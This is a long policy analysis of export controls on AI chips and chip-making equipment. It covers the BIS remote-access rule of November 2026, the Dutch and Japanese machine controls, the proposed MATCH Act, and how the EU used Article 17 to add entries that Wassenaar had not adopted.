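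The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

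BIS made the export of a chip depend on how the data centre will use it, rather than redefining renting as an export. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies worldwide, so it covers a data centre in France or Japan as well as one in Malaysia. Because it applies to exports and transfers abroad, it does not appear to cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

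An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so DeepSeek's cluster was about 2.7 times the threshold. Several hundred H100s are enough to run a model for many customers or adapt an existing one, but companies train leading models on far larger clusters.

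Operators must count "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. These chips would be of limited use for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but they would work well for running separate copies of a finished model.

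A supplier that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the de minimis rule, even after a foreign manufacturer has built the chip into a server. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Operators that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

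The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications for large-scale renting case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own chips in Singapore faces a stricter policy, a presumption of refusal. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees, because it argues that they do not pose the same threat. An operator may find it difficult to prove that a customer such as ByteDance, which develops both recommender systems and language models, is renting chips only for the exempt purpose.

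Lawyers also expect a dispute over earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of those projects. If BIS pursued the projects, operators could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

Exporters now also need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS attributes this to "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. None of the five countries belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Singapore is on the list even though its export controls are similar to those of members.

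Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the required reports go to BIS. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier system, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep bringing in chips while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for a licence. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Singapore would still need a licence for chips it used to provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

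The exemption has a security rationale because American companies are easier for BIS to supervise and punish. It also gives those companies an advantage over local operators in a fast-growing market. Singapore's government responded cautiously, saying it was studying the rule, consulting affected companies and exploring with U.S. authorities how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

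**Measures against other governments.** BIS plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The measures it is considering against them include import restrictions, new licence requirements for AI chips and a lower status in the U.S. export-control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. The import restrictions would affect even goods unrelated to chips. BIS has not defined "tolerate evasion", so governments cannot easily tell how much enforcement would be enough.

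In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the congressional Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as an important step. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

### Why the government acts alone

BIS justifies the November rule by arguing that companies could use rented computing power to train models that help to develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. This argument would support a shared control just as well as a unilateral one.

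The reasons for not waiting come mostly from officials' other statements. In 2022 Jake Sullivan set the goal of keeping the largest possible lead over China, which Wassenaar's members cannot take into account, and the Arrangement could not have acted nearly as fast as the United States did alone. The government planned to act first and bring in allies afterwards. When it announced the October 2022 rule, a senior official conceded to reporters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join, and that American companies could suffer if foreign competitors remained free to sell.

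Speed is the clearest benefit of acting unilaterally. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. A threshold proposed to Wassenaar could take 21 months to reach EU law. When Nvidia redesigned the A100 and H100 for China, BIS could also respond within about a year, without the new negotiations that a consensus body would have required.

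BIS can also impose a licence requirement in secret, by sending a letter to one company instead of publishing a rule. Outsiders learn of the requirement only if the company discloses it, as Nvidia did with the H20. Licence decisions are confidential too. The House committee's figures on H200 approvals appeared six months after the last decision they covered. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter describe the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, as pressing staff to speed up those approvals. BIS says it has a long record of transparency with Congress about its H200 licences.

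Secrecy protects commercial information and prevents buyers from stockpiling before a control begins. It also means that allies can learn little from the published list about what the United States actually permits. The list's thresholds for AI chips stayed the same in 2025 and 2026, while H20 sales went from unrestricted to banned to licensed, and H200 sales went from near-certain refusal to approval for hundreds of thousands of chips.

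The president can offer to relax a control without asking Congress or any other government, which is useful in negotiations with China but makes it risky for allies to adopt matching controls. An ally that does so has to change its own law, accept lost sales and perhaps face Chinese retaliation. If the United States then relaxes its policy as part of a trade deal, American companies can return to the Chinese market while the ally is still amending its rules. The EU's AI-chip entry took effect in November 2025, and President Trump announced the H200 sales the following month. EU governments can also license sales under their entry, so they could do the same, but the U.S. change weakened the argument that they had joined a common effort to keep such chips from China.

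Allies cannot easily predict these changes from the government's stated aims. In 2022 it wanted to preserve America's technological lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. In January 2026 BIS cited maintaining "technological superiority" as a reason to allow the sale of some of those chips to China. Ten months later it began to require a licence for any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It had already approved the sale of more than 1,100 times as many chips, of similar or greater speed, to Chinese-linked companies.

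## How the Netherlands and Japan came to control chip-making machines

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chip-making machines as well as chips. It depended on its allies much more for the machine controls than for the chip controls, because Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling their own machines to China and might develop replacements for the American ones. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023. This is the main case so far in which other supplier countries have matched a unilateral U.S. control.

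### Why the U.S. rule needed partners

An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Some machines deposit thin layers of material on a silicon disk called a wafer. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern by shining light through a mask, and other machines etch away unwanted material or inspect the result. A plant that lacks any essential kind of machine cannot make the chip.

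No single country makes every type of chip-making machine. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. American companies were the main or only suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment. The U.S. rule listed 11 types of advanced machine that, according to CSIS, had no foreign substitute. China had for several years bought over 60 per cent of its imported chip-making equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher.

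The United States risked "backfill", in which foreign companies take over the sales American ones have to give up. Tokyo Electron, for example, already competed with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching. Where American companies dominated, a rival would have needed to spend billions on research to win a small share of the market. If they were shut out of China, that investment might pay off, and the rival could later use its new machines to compete with the Americans elsewhere. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Both figures are expert guesses, but allied support would have been valuable even if the difference were much smaller.

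The U.S. government therefore wanted the allies to stop their companies from backfilling and to restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines, which had no American equivalent.

### From the U.S. rule to the allied rules

In 2019, before the negotiations, the Netherlands stopped licensing sales to China of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The negotiations were mainly about less advanced machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

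In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement that some officials preferred to call an "understanding" because some details were not settled. The governments published no text. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, reported that the Netherlands and Japan would each draft their own measures instead of adopting the American regulations, and that the Dutch government was declining to give details, which worried ASML's investors.

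The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March. Japan announced its own later that month, issued the regulations on 23 May and put them into force on 23 July. The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September, almost 11 months after the U.S. rule. ASML could use existing licences to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, although the Dutch government partly revoked one of these licences shortly before then.

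The first Dutch rule covered ASML's immersion machines from the NXT:2000i model upwards, but not two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Chinese plants could still use these to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over the two older models when they were bound for plants making advanced chips in China. It set their de minimis threshold at zero, so that any controlled American content brought them under its rules. BIS exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list.

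The Netherlands did that on 7 September 2024, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one for permission to export the two models. The day before, the United States had issued new controls on chip-making and quantum technology, with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent controls. Japan's additional controls followed on 8 September, according to CSIS. The three governments probably coordinated the timing.

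### How the three sets of rules differ

The allies adopted the same general policy but not the same rules.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 11 advanced types at first, more from October 2023; also ordinary machines for plants making advanced chips | 23 types, including lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection | Newer immersion lithography and some deposition machines; two older immersion models from September 2024 |
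| Destinations | China at first; Macau and other arms-embargoed countries added | All, with a simpler procedure for 42 | All outside the EU |
| Licence policy | Refusal presumed for Chinese-owned plants | No published presumption of refusal | No published presumption of refusal |
| Servicing | Restricts parts, expertise and work by Americans | Restricts listed goods and related know-how | Restricts listed goods, software and know-how |

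Japan's list looks the longest, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how much trade a rule affects. Nearly half of Japan's items concern thin-film deposition, according to DIGITIMES, and about ten Japanese suppliers make machines on the list.

More importantly, the United States also controls machines by what the buyer will use them for. An ordinary American etching machine can be sold without a licence to a Chinese plant that makes older chips, but not to one that makes advanced chips. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's leading foundry, which had both kinds of plant in 2022. The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023 listed machines but had no similar rule for advanced plants. A Japanese company could therefore sell an unlisted machine to a plant that an American competitor could not supply without a licence. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that observers called the allied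 response "piecemeal", and finds substantial gaps between the American and allied systems.

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as its target, although the American rule did. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government did "not have one particular country in mind", and the Dutch letter did not mention China, Japan or the United States. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* says both governments probably wanted to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

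As a result, the allied rules formally apply to more countries than the American one. A Japanese company needs a licence to sell a listed machine even to an American customer. However, Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes a simpler application process for 42 countries and territories. Hogan Lovells calls these part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they include Taiwan, which is not a member. China is not among the 42, so Japan's rule is less neutral in practice than on paper.

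The U.S. government's default was to refuse licences for advanced machines going to Chinese-owned plants. It reviewed applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from trusted countries, and soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep supplying theirs. The Dutch and Japanese governments can refuse licences as consistently as the U.S. government does, but their rules don't show whether they will. Before the Dutch rule appeared, CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government might never publish a change from case-by-case review to refusal by default.

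Chip-making machines need maintenance, spare parts and software updates for as long as they run. The October 2022 rule restricted components and expertise as well as machines, and its limits on U.S. persons also apply to servicing machines that advanced Chinese plants bought before the rule.

The 2023 Dutch and Japanese rules have no such limits on people. A Dutch engineer might need a licence to bring a listed component or send controlled software, but not to repair a machine using unlisted parts. In March 2024 the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, said the United States was pressing its allies to restrict the servicing of important equipment. A servicing ban would also affect machines that China had bought legally before the controls, so it could do more immediate damage than a ban on new sales.

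### What China bought before the rules took effect

According to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers had been buying equipment as fast as they could even before October 2022 because they expected controls. Japan then gave them almost four months' notice before its rule took effect, and the Netherlands gave them almost six.

According to Chinese customs figures, China imported nearly $40 billion of chip-making equipment in 2023, about 14 per cent more than in 2022, although its total imports fell. In December 2023, the last month in which ASML could use the old licences, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

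ASML's quarterly results show the same surge. The values in the table are calculated from its total machine sales and the share that went to China.

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 8% | €0.4 billion | Dutch and Japanese announcements |
| Spring 2023 | 24% | €1.3 billion | Japan issues its rule |
| Summer 2023 | 46% | €2.4 billion | Both rules take effect |
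| Autumn 2023 | 39% | €2.2 billion | Last shipments under old Dutch licences |
| Early 2024 | 49% | €1.9 billion | None |
| Spring 2024 | 49% | €2.3 billion | None |
| Summer 2024 | 47% | €2.8 billion | Dutch extension |
| Autumn 2024 | 27% | €1.9 billion | U.S. package of December |

These figures overstate the effect of delay. ASML said it was catching up on old Chinese orders, of which it had previously filled less than half, while customers elsewhere were postponing deliveries. Most of the machines were also for making older kinds of chip, and no government restricted those sales. This helps explain why sales to China stayed high in the first half of 2024, when the newest immersion machines were already subject to export controls.

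In January 2024, ASML estimated that the Dutch and American controls together would affect 10 to 15 per cent of its Chinese sales, measured against 2023. That is about €0.6 billion to €1 billion a year, or roughly a dozen immersion machines. A dozen machines can matter a great deal to a country trying to build a few advanced plants, since each can run for many years with proper servicing. ASML's figures also exclude Japanese equipment, and the delay may have been just as useful to Chinese buyers of that equipment.

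### Why the allies agreed

The three governments shared some concern about China's military use of advanced chips. The Dutch letter said the controls should keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction. It also listed two aims that go beyond Wassenaar's mandate: avoiding long-term strategic dependencies and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The second is close to the U.S. government's aim of keeping a lead. EU states accepted common controls on some of these machines in 2025, which suggests that the concern extended beyond the Dutch government, though most of those states had no large toolmaker and so gave up little.

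A shared concern does not explain the timing well. The Netherlands and Japan had not announced such controls before the United States acted, and Arab News (2023) describes the Japanese rule as following an American call for similar steps. In *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion*, van Gerven (2023) argues from Politico's reporting that the Dutch had little choice, because the United States could have imposed powerful measures alone. The United States did have that power, because ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California and the foreign direct product rule offered a way to claim authority over machines made abroad.

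The accusation of coercion fits the 2024 Dutch extension better than the original understanding. By then BIS required an American licence for the two older immersion models, a requirement the Netherlands could end by controlling them itself. The press also reported in the summer of 2024 that the United States had warned both allies that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. In its December 2024 package, the United States rewarded both countries for having their own controls by giving them exemptions. Reinette Klever, the Dutch trade minister at the time, gave security as her reason for the extension. That may also be true, but the government had a strong incentive to act whatever it thought of the risk.

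The negotiations also let the allies write narrower rules, avoid naming China and keep their own licensing decisions. The United States had first accepted losses for its own companies, which CSIS says was a deliberate way to show that it was not asking allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. If the United States had dictated the terms, the allied rules would probably have covered servicing and ordinary machines for advanced plants, which mattered to the Americans.

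Shared concern probably made both governments willing to restrict the newest machines, while American pressure determined when they acted and, in the Dutch case, how far they went in 2024. Because there were few suppliers, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree on restrictions without Russia or the other Wassenaar members. But this hurt the Dutch politically in Europe. Duchâtel (2023), in *Europe in the New World of Export Controls*, reports that critics accused them of acting outside the EU framework and undermining the legitimate purpose of export controls.

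### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, says it would close "the allied gap" by giving the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match U.S. restrictions. The original bill would also have banned sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese companies for restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

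A revised text that went before a House committee later that month, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), shows how such a deadline would work:

1. Within 90 days, U.S. agencies identify the "chokepoint" machines and components that no country of concern makes in comparable volume and quality, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
2. American diplomats ask allied suppliers to control those machines for the whole of China, presume refusal for sales to those plants, and require licences for servicing there.
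3. After 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60 days, the agencies tell Congress which allies have not complied.
4. The Commerce Department then applies U.S. controls to those allies' products, for instance by removing their existing exemptions.

Under this text, the United States could control a foreign machine that contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost all modern machines contain such a chip. An ally's rules would need "the same practical effect" as the American ones, though not the same wording. If an ally later weakened its controls, even through the way it handled licence applications, the agencies would have to reimpose the U.S. controls. The ally would thus lose much of the freedom over individual sales that Wassenaar leaves to its members and that the 2023 understanding preserved.

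On 8 December 2026, lawmakers included a version of the bill in the annual defence legislation. This version sets the deadline at 150 days, requires a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories, and expires after five years, according to Stan (2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). It exempts factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the text was softer than the original but would still stop sales of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

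According to Stan, the same legislation would require Commerce to deny applications to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies. McGuire says this would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If the legislation passes, allies would have somewhat more assurance that a president will not relax the chip controls while they tighten theirs.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, calling its reach beyond U.S. borders unacceptable between partners. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Before the bill's sponsors softened it, up to $9 billion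 of ASML's sales were at risk, according to an earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. He told reporters there that he thought it had a more than 90 per cent chance of passing, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026). The House could vote that week.

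A 150-day deadline would give the allies little time. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took almost six months to put its rule into force and the Netherlands took more than seven. They could act faster now that they have rules to amend. The Dutch extension of September 2024 took effect the day after its announcement. A public deadline would also give Chinese buyers up to five months to order machines and spare parts before the new controls begin.

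## How states adopt the same entries without consensus

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree on the machine controls among themselves because few other countries make the machines. More governments had an interest in quantum computers, metal 3D printers and the other technologies that Wassenaar's members had discussed but not listed. In 2024 these governments began adding nearly the same entries to their own laws. Controls that several states adopt in parallel, but a whole regime does not, are called plurilateral. In November 2025 the EU added such entries, including one for AI chips, to the common list that binds all 27 of its members.

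### Parallel national lists

A timeline by CSIS shows eleven states changing their controls within eight months.

| Date in 2024 | State | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | National list with semiconductors and quantum technology |
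| 1 August | Spain | Stricter dual-use rules |
| 14 August | Australia | Update of its strategic goods list |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum items, chip-making equipment, transistor know-how, 3D printing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Chip-making equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, electron microscopes |
| 15 September | Finland | New export-control act |
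| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

The dates don't all mark the same step. The British date, for example, is when ministers laid the UK government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) before Parliament. The regulations took effect on 1 April.

Several governments presented their lists as a way to repair the existing system. Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and Norway argued that its controls would work only if as many countries as possible introduced the same ones.

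A government acting this way needs nobody's consent, but it can also leave out any item it does not want to control. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) found that EU governments were updating their lists with little coordination. According to CSIS, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU warned that smaller companies were struggling with conflicting national rules.

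### How the U.S. licence exception rewards matching

BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), in force since 6 September 2024, gave other governments a reason to copy the entries closely. The rule required a licence to export the new items to any country, including allies, but it also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which removes that requirement for countries with equivalent controls on the same item.

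BIS gave most of these items numbers with a 9 as the first digit after the letter, such as 4A906 for quantum computers. It could not use a 5, as the EU later did, because the U.S. list already had 500-series numbers for firearms and spacecraft. BIS also invoked section 1758 for these items, which it had not done in the AI-chip rule of October 2022, so the U.S. government must by law propose them to Wassenaar.

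An American company can ship a quantum computer to Japan without a licence because BIS recognised Japan's matching control on 17 September 2024. It would need a licence to ship one to South Korea, which was not in BIS's table of recognised countries at the end of that year. BIS presumes approval for most Wassenaar members, including South Korea, so it would very probably grant the licence. This licence exception therefore saves allies paperwork and delay, but it does not allow sales that BIS would otherwise forbid.

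BIS grants recognition item by item. Its table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), listed 14 partner countries on 2 December 2024, but few had matched every item.

| U.S. entry | Item | Partners recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 4A906 | Quantum computers | 14 |
| 3B903 | Electron microscopes for inspecting chips | 14 |
| 3E905 | Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | 13 |
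| 2B910 | Metal 3D printers | 5 |
| 3B001.q | Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 5 |
| 3A090, 4A090 | AI chips and computers containing them | Not eligible |

Only the United Kingdom, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands appeared in every row of BIS's table. France and Germany had matched the quantum-computer entry but not the one for 3D printers.

BIS tests whether a partner's technical parameters "substantially align" with the American ones. Under that wording, a government that listed the right products could qualify even if it approved every sale to China. The proposed MATCH Act would set a much more demanding test, based on the practical effect of an ally's controls.

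The exception does not cover AI chips. In 2024 BIS had little reason to include them, because exporters did not need a licence to send AI chips to most allies. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send them to any foreign data centre that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies. EU countries such as France are not exempt, although the EU list has had a matching entry for AI chips for a year.

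### National lists inside the EU

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, contains a common control list called Annex I. Article 9 lets a member state control other items for reasons of public security or human rights. The state notifies the European Commission and the other members, and the Commission publishes the national list in the EU's Official Journal.

Article 10 lets a member state require a licence for an item on another member state's published national list without adopting a list of its own. To do so, its authorities must inform the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

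*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the compilation published that July. The Dutch list covers chip-making equipment, and Finland's covers high-performance chips, such as graphics and tensor processors, and related computers and know-how.

The Finnish list matters mainly if it covers chips below the EU threshold, because the EU entry already covers the faster ones. Suppose it includes a chip with a TPP of 5,000, which a dealer in Munich could normally export without a licence. If German officials suspected that the buyer was a weapons laboratory, they could notify the dealer and require a licence based on the Finnish entry. Some of the Finnish list may duplicate EU law. According to *Export Control News* (2026), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the government sent parliament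 a bill on 5 November 2026 to remove overlaps between the national act and the EU regulation.

National lists have a weakness in a single market, because most dual-use goods move between member states without a licence. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, pointed out that a company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping", according to WorldECR. Article 10 helps only if officials in the second country learn of the sale in time.

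### The white paper and the search for a common list

In its January 2024 white paper on export controls, the Commission made four proposals, which its 2026 implementation report summarises:

- adding items to Annex I that the multilateral regimes had not listed because of delays in their decisions
- a forum where senior officials would coordinate export-control policy
- a procedure for coordinating new national lists
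- an early evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation

A public consultation received 23 replies. Most of the industry groups CSIS quotes wanted more coordination. Some, such as VDMA, wanted to build on the texts already discussed at Wassenaar, while two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own export-control regime.

EU governments can share draft national control lists with the Commission and one another and receive comments before adopting them, under a voluntary procedure recommended in 2025 and described in EU Reporter's *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls*. This may make the lists more alike, but it cannot stop a government from adopting different controls.

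Ministers discussed the common list in May 2024. They asked member states to apply the existing regulation "first and foremost" and suggested considering a new law for controls that the regimes had not formally accepted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024). CSIS describes the idea as a "temporary introduction of new items" to Annex I. Dombrovskis welcomed the ministers' commitment to work on controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia".

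The Commission used a power it already had instead of proposing a new law, which would have had to pass through the European Parliament and the Council. That process can take years.

### Article 17 and the notice of 23 May 2025

Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I by delegated act, a regulation that the Commission writes under powers granted in an earlier law. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. The Council can object only by qualified majority, so a single government cannot stop the act at that stage.

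The Commission's amendments under this power must conform to commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the export-control regimes, or under treaties they have ratified. Before 2025, the Commission used this power to copy changes the regimes had already made to their own lists.

The new step came on 23 May 2025, when EU governments notified the European Commission, a day or two after telling Wassenaar's other members about their joint declaration. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records their statement that "they have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". The Commission treated this as the commitment that Article 17 requires. It adopted the regulation on 8 September, and the new list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the notice.

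The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) explains that this update, unlike earlier ones, included entries based on commitments that member states had made as members of Wassenaar but that "have not yet been added" to Wassenaar's own list. The Commission put these entries in a separate 500 series, so an exporter can tell from the number 3A501 that the entry did not come from a multilateral regime. The legal obligation is the same as for 3A001. According to Hogan Lovells, the EU had never before added emerging-technology items to its list without the regimes' agreement.

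### Whether Article 17 allows it

The wording of Article 17 supports the Commission's reading. It refers to commitments that states have accepted, and does not say that a regime must have adopted the corresponding list entry. Wassenaar decisions are political commitments that governments carry out under national law, and members have long reserved the right to control unlisted items. EU governments also notified the other members, so they acted in their capacity as participating states.

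A critic can reply that members of a consensus body accept a commitment as members only when the body agrees to it. Until then, the 27 EU governments have only made a promise to one another. Wassenaar's 16 members outside the EU are not obliged to control the same items, and at least one of them seems to have opposed some of the texts. If a declaration is enough, EU governments can meet the condition for using Article 17 whenever they like, and that condition limits the Commission's power much less.

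The wording is awkward because Cyprus does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and so cannot have accepted the commitments as a member. This may be why the notice includes the word "also". If so, all 27 governments accepted the commitments, and the 26 that belong to Wassenaar also did so as members. But Article 17 mentions only commitments accepted as members of a regime or by ratifying a treaty, so it is unclear whether Cyprus's promise would count on its own.

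Earlier statements also weaken the Commission's case. WorldECR reports that the Commission itself said the EU has no authority to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on cyber-surveillance items. In May 2024, ministers considered a new law, which they would have had less reason to do if they had been confident that Article 17 was enough.

In practice, the Commission's reading has prevailed so far. The University of Liège notes that the regulation was published after the two-month objection period, so neither Parliament nor the Council had blocked it. Their failure to object does not settle what Article 17 means. An exporter refused a licence for a 500-series item could challenge the entry before a national court, which could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

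The Commission's case is stronger for a text that nearly all Wassenaar members had negotiated and were ready to adopt than for one that EU governments had drafted by themselves, because the first looks more like a commitment connected with the regime. The AI-chip entry could be either, since the public record does not show what members discussed.

SIPRI warns that widespread controls aimed at particular states, or at purely strategic goals, could undermine the legitimacy of the regimes. The 500 series is less open to this criticism than the American chip controls because its entries apply to exports to every country outside the EU. But it shows other Wassenaar members that a large group can go ahead without them, which may give them less reason to compromise.

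### Hungary and the other sceptics

According to the Commission's notice, all member states accepted the commitments. That includes Hungary, which was an obvious candidate to refuse because its government had held up several EU measures against Russia. Neither the regulation nor its memorandum records a reservation by any country. These documents are good evidence that Hungary consented, but they do not give its reasons.

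Other governments, including some of the larger ones, had earlier resisted a more unified EU export policy. The 2025 regulation required them to accept little further unification, because national authorities still decide on licences and no text names China. WorldECR also reports the white paper's argument that, without a common position, individual member states are exposed to outside pressure. The Dutch government had experienced this over ASML's machines, and other governments with an important supplier could expect the same.

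The Commission relied on consensus among the 27 EU states instead of the 42 in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia could no longer block an entry, but the Commission's legal argument depended on every EU government having accepted the same commitments. If one refused next time, the Commission would have to argue that acceptance by the other 26 was enough, or leave the item to national lists.

### The 2026 update

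The Commission used the same power in Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, in force since 20 November 2026. Besides the new chips and chip-making equipment in the 500 series, AEB lists equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, 3D printers for energetic materials (explosives and propellants), and technology for gas-turbine compressors.

Some of these items seem to have started as national controls. Spain's list, published in July 2026, included 3D-printing equipment for energetic materials, and the Commission announced an EU entry for such equipment two months later. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* lists quantum computers, electron microscopes, etching equipment and metal 3D printers among the items that moved from Finnish to EU control. A national list can thus serve as a trial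 for a common one, with one country's exporters bearing the burden first.

Between the two updates, the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts came up for renewal. Lawmakers had granted it for five years from 9 September 2021, and the Commission had to report on its use nine months before it expired. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late. It covers seven delegated acts and discusses the 2025 regulation in half a sentence. In it, the Commission asks for a "tacit extension" of five more years. EU laws normally let Parliament and the Council oppose such an extension until three months before the power expires. If that deadline applied here, it had passed before they received the report.

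### Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada

The United Kingdom has its own list but has stayed close to the EU's. In November 2025, the UK government's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) announced regulations to align British controls with "international commitments and recent EU regulatory changes". A year later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced further regulations on chip-making equipment, advanced computing, specialised materials and the changes agreed in the regimes in 2025. These regulations, SI 2026/1150, were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, eleven days after the EU's update. British ministers can control an item without citing a regime commitment, so they do not face the legal question that Article 17 raises for the Commission.

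South Korea followed the American AI-chip entry before moving to the EU's. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm BKL, describes a national entry, 3A903, that covered chips with both a TPP of at least 6,000 and links carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. The link condition resembles the one BIS dropped in 2023. Nvidia's H800 far exceeds the TPP threshold but would have fallen outside the Korean entry because of its slower links.

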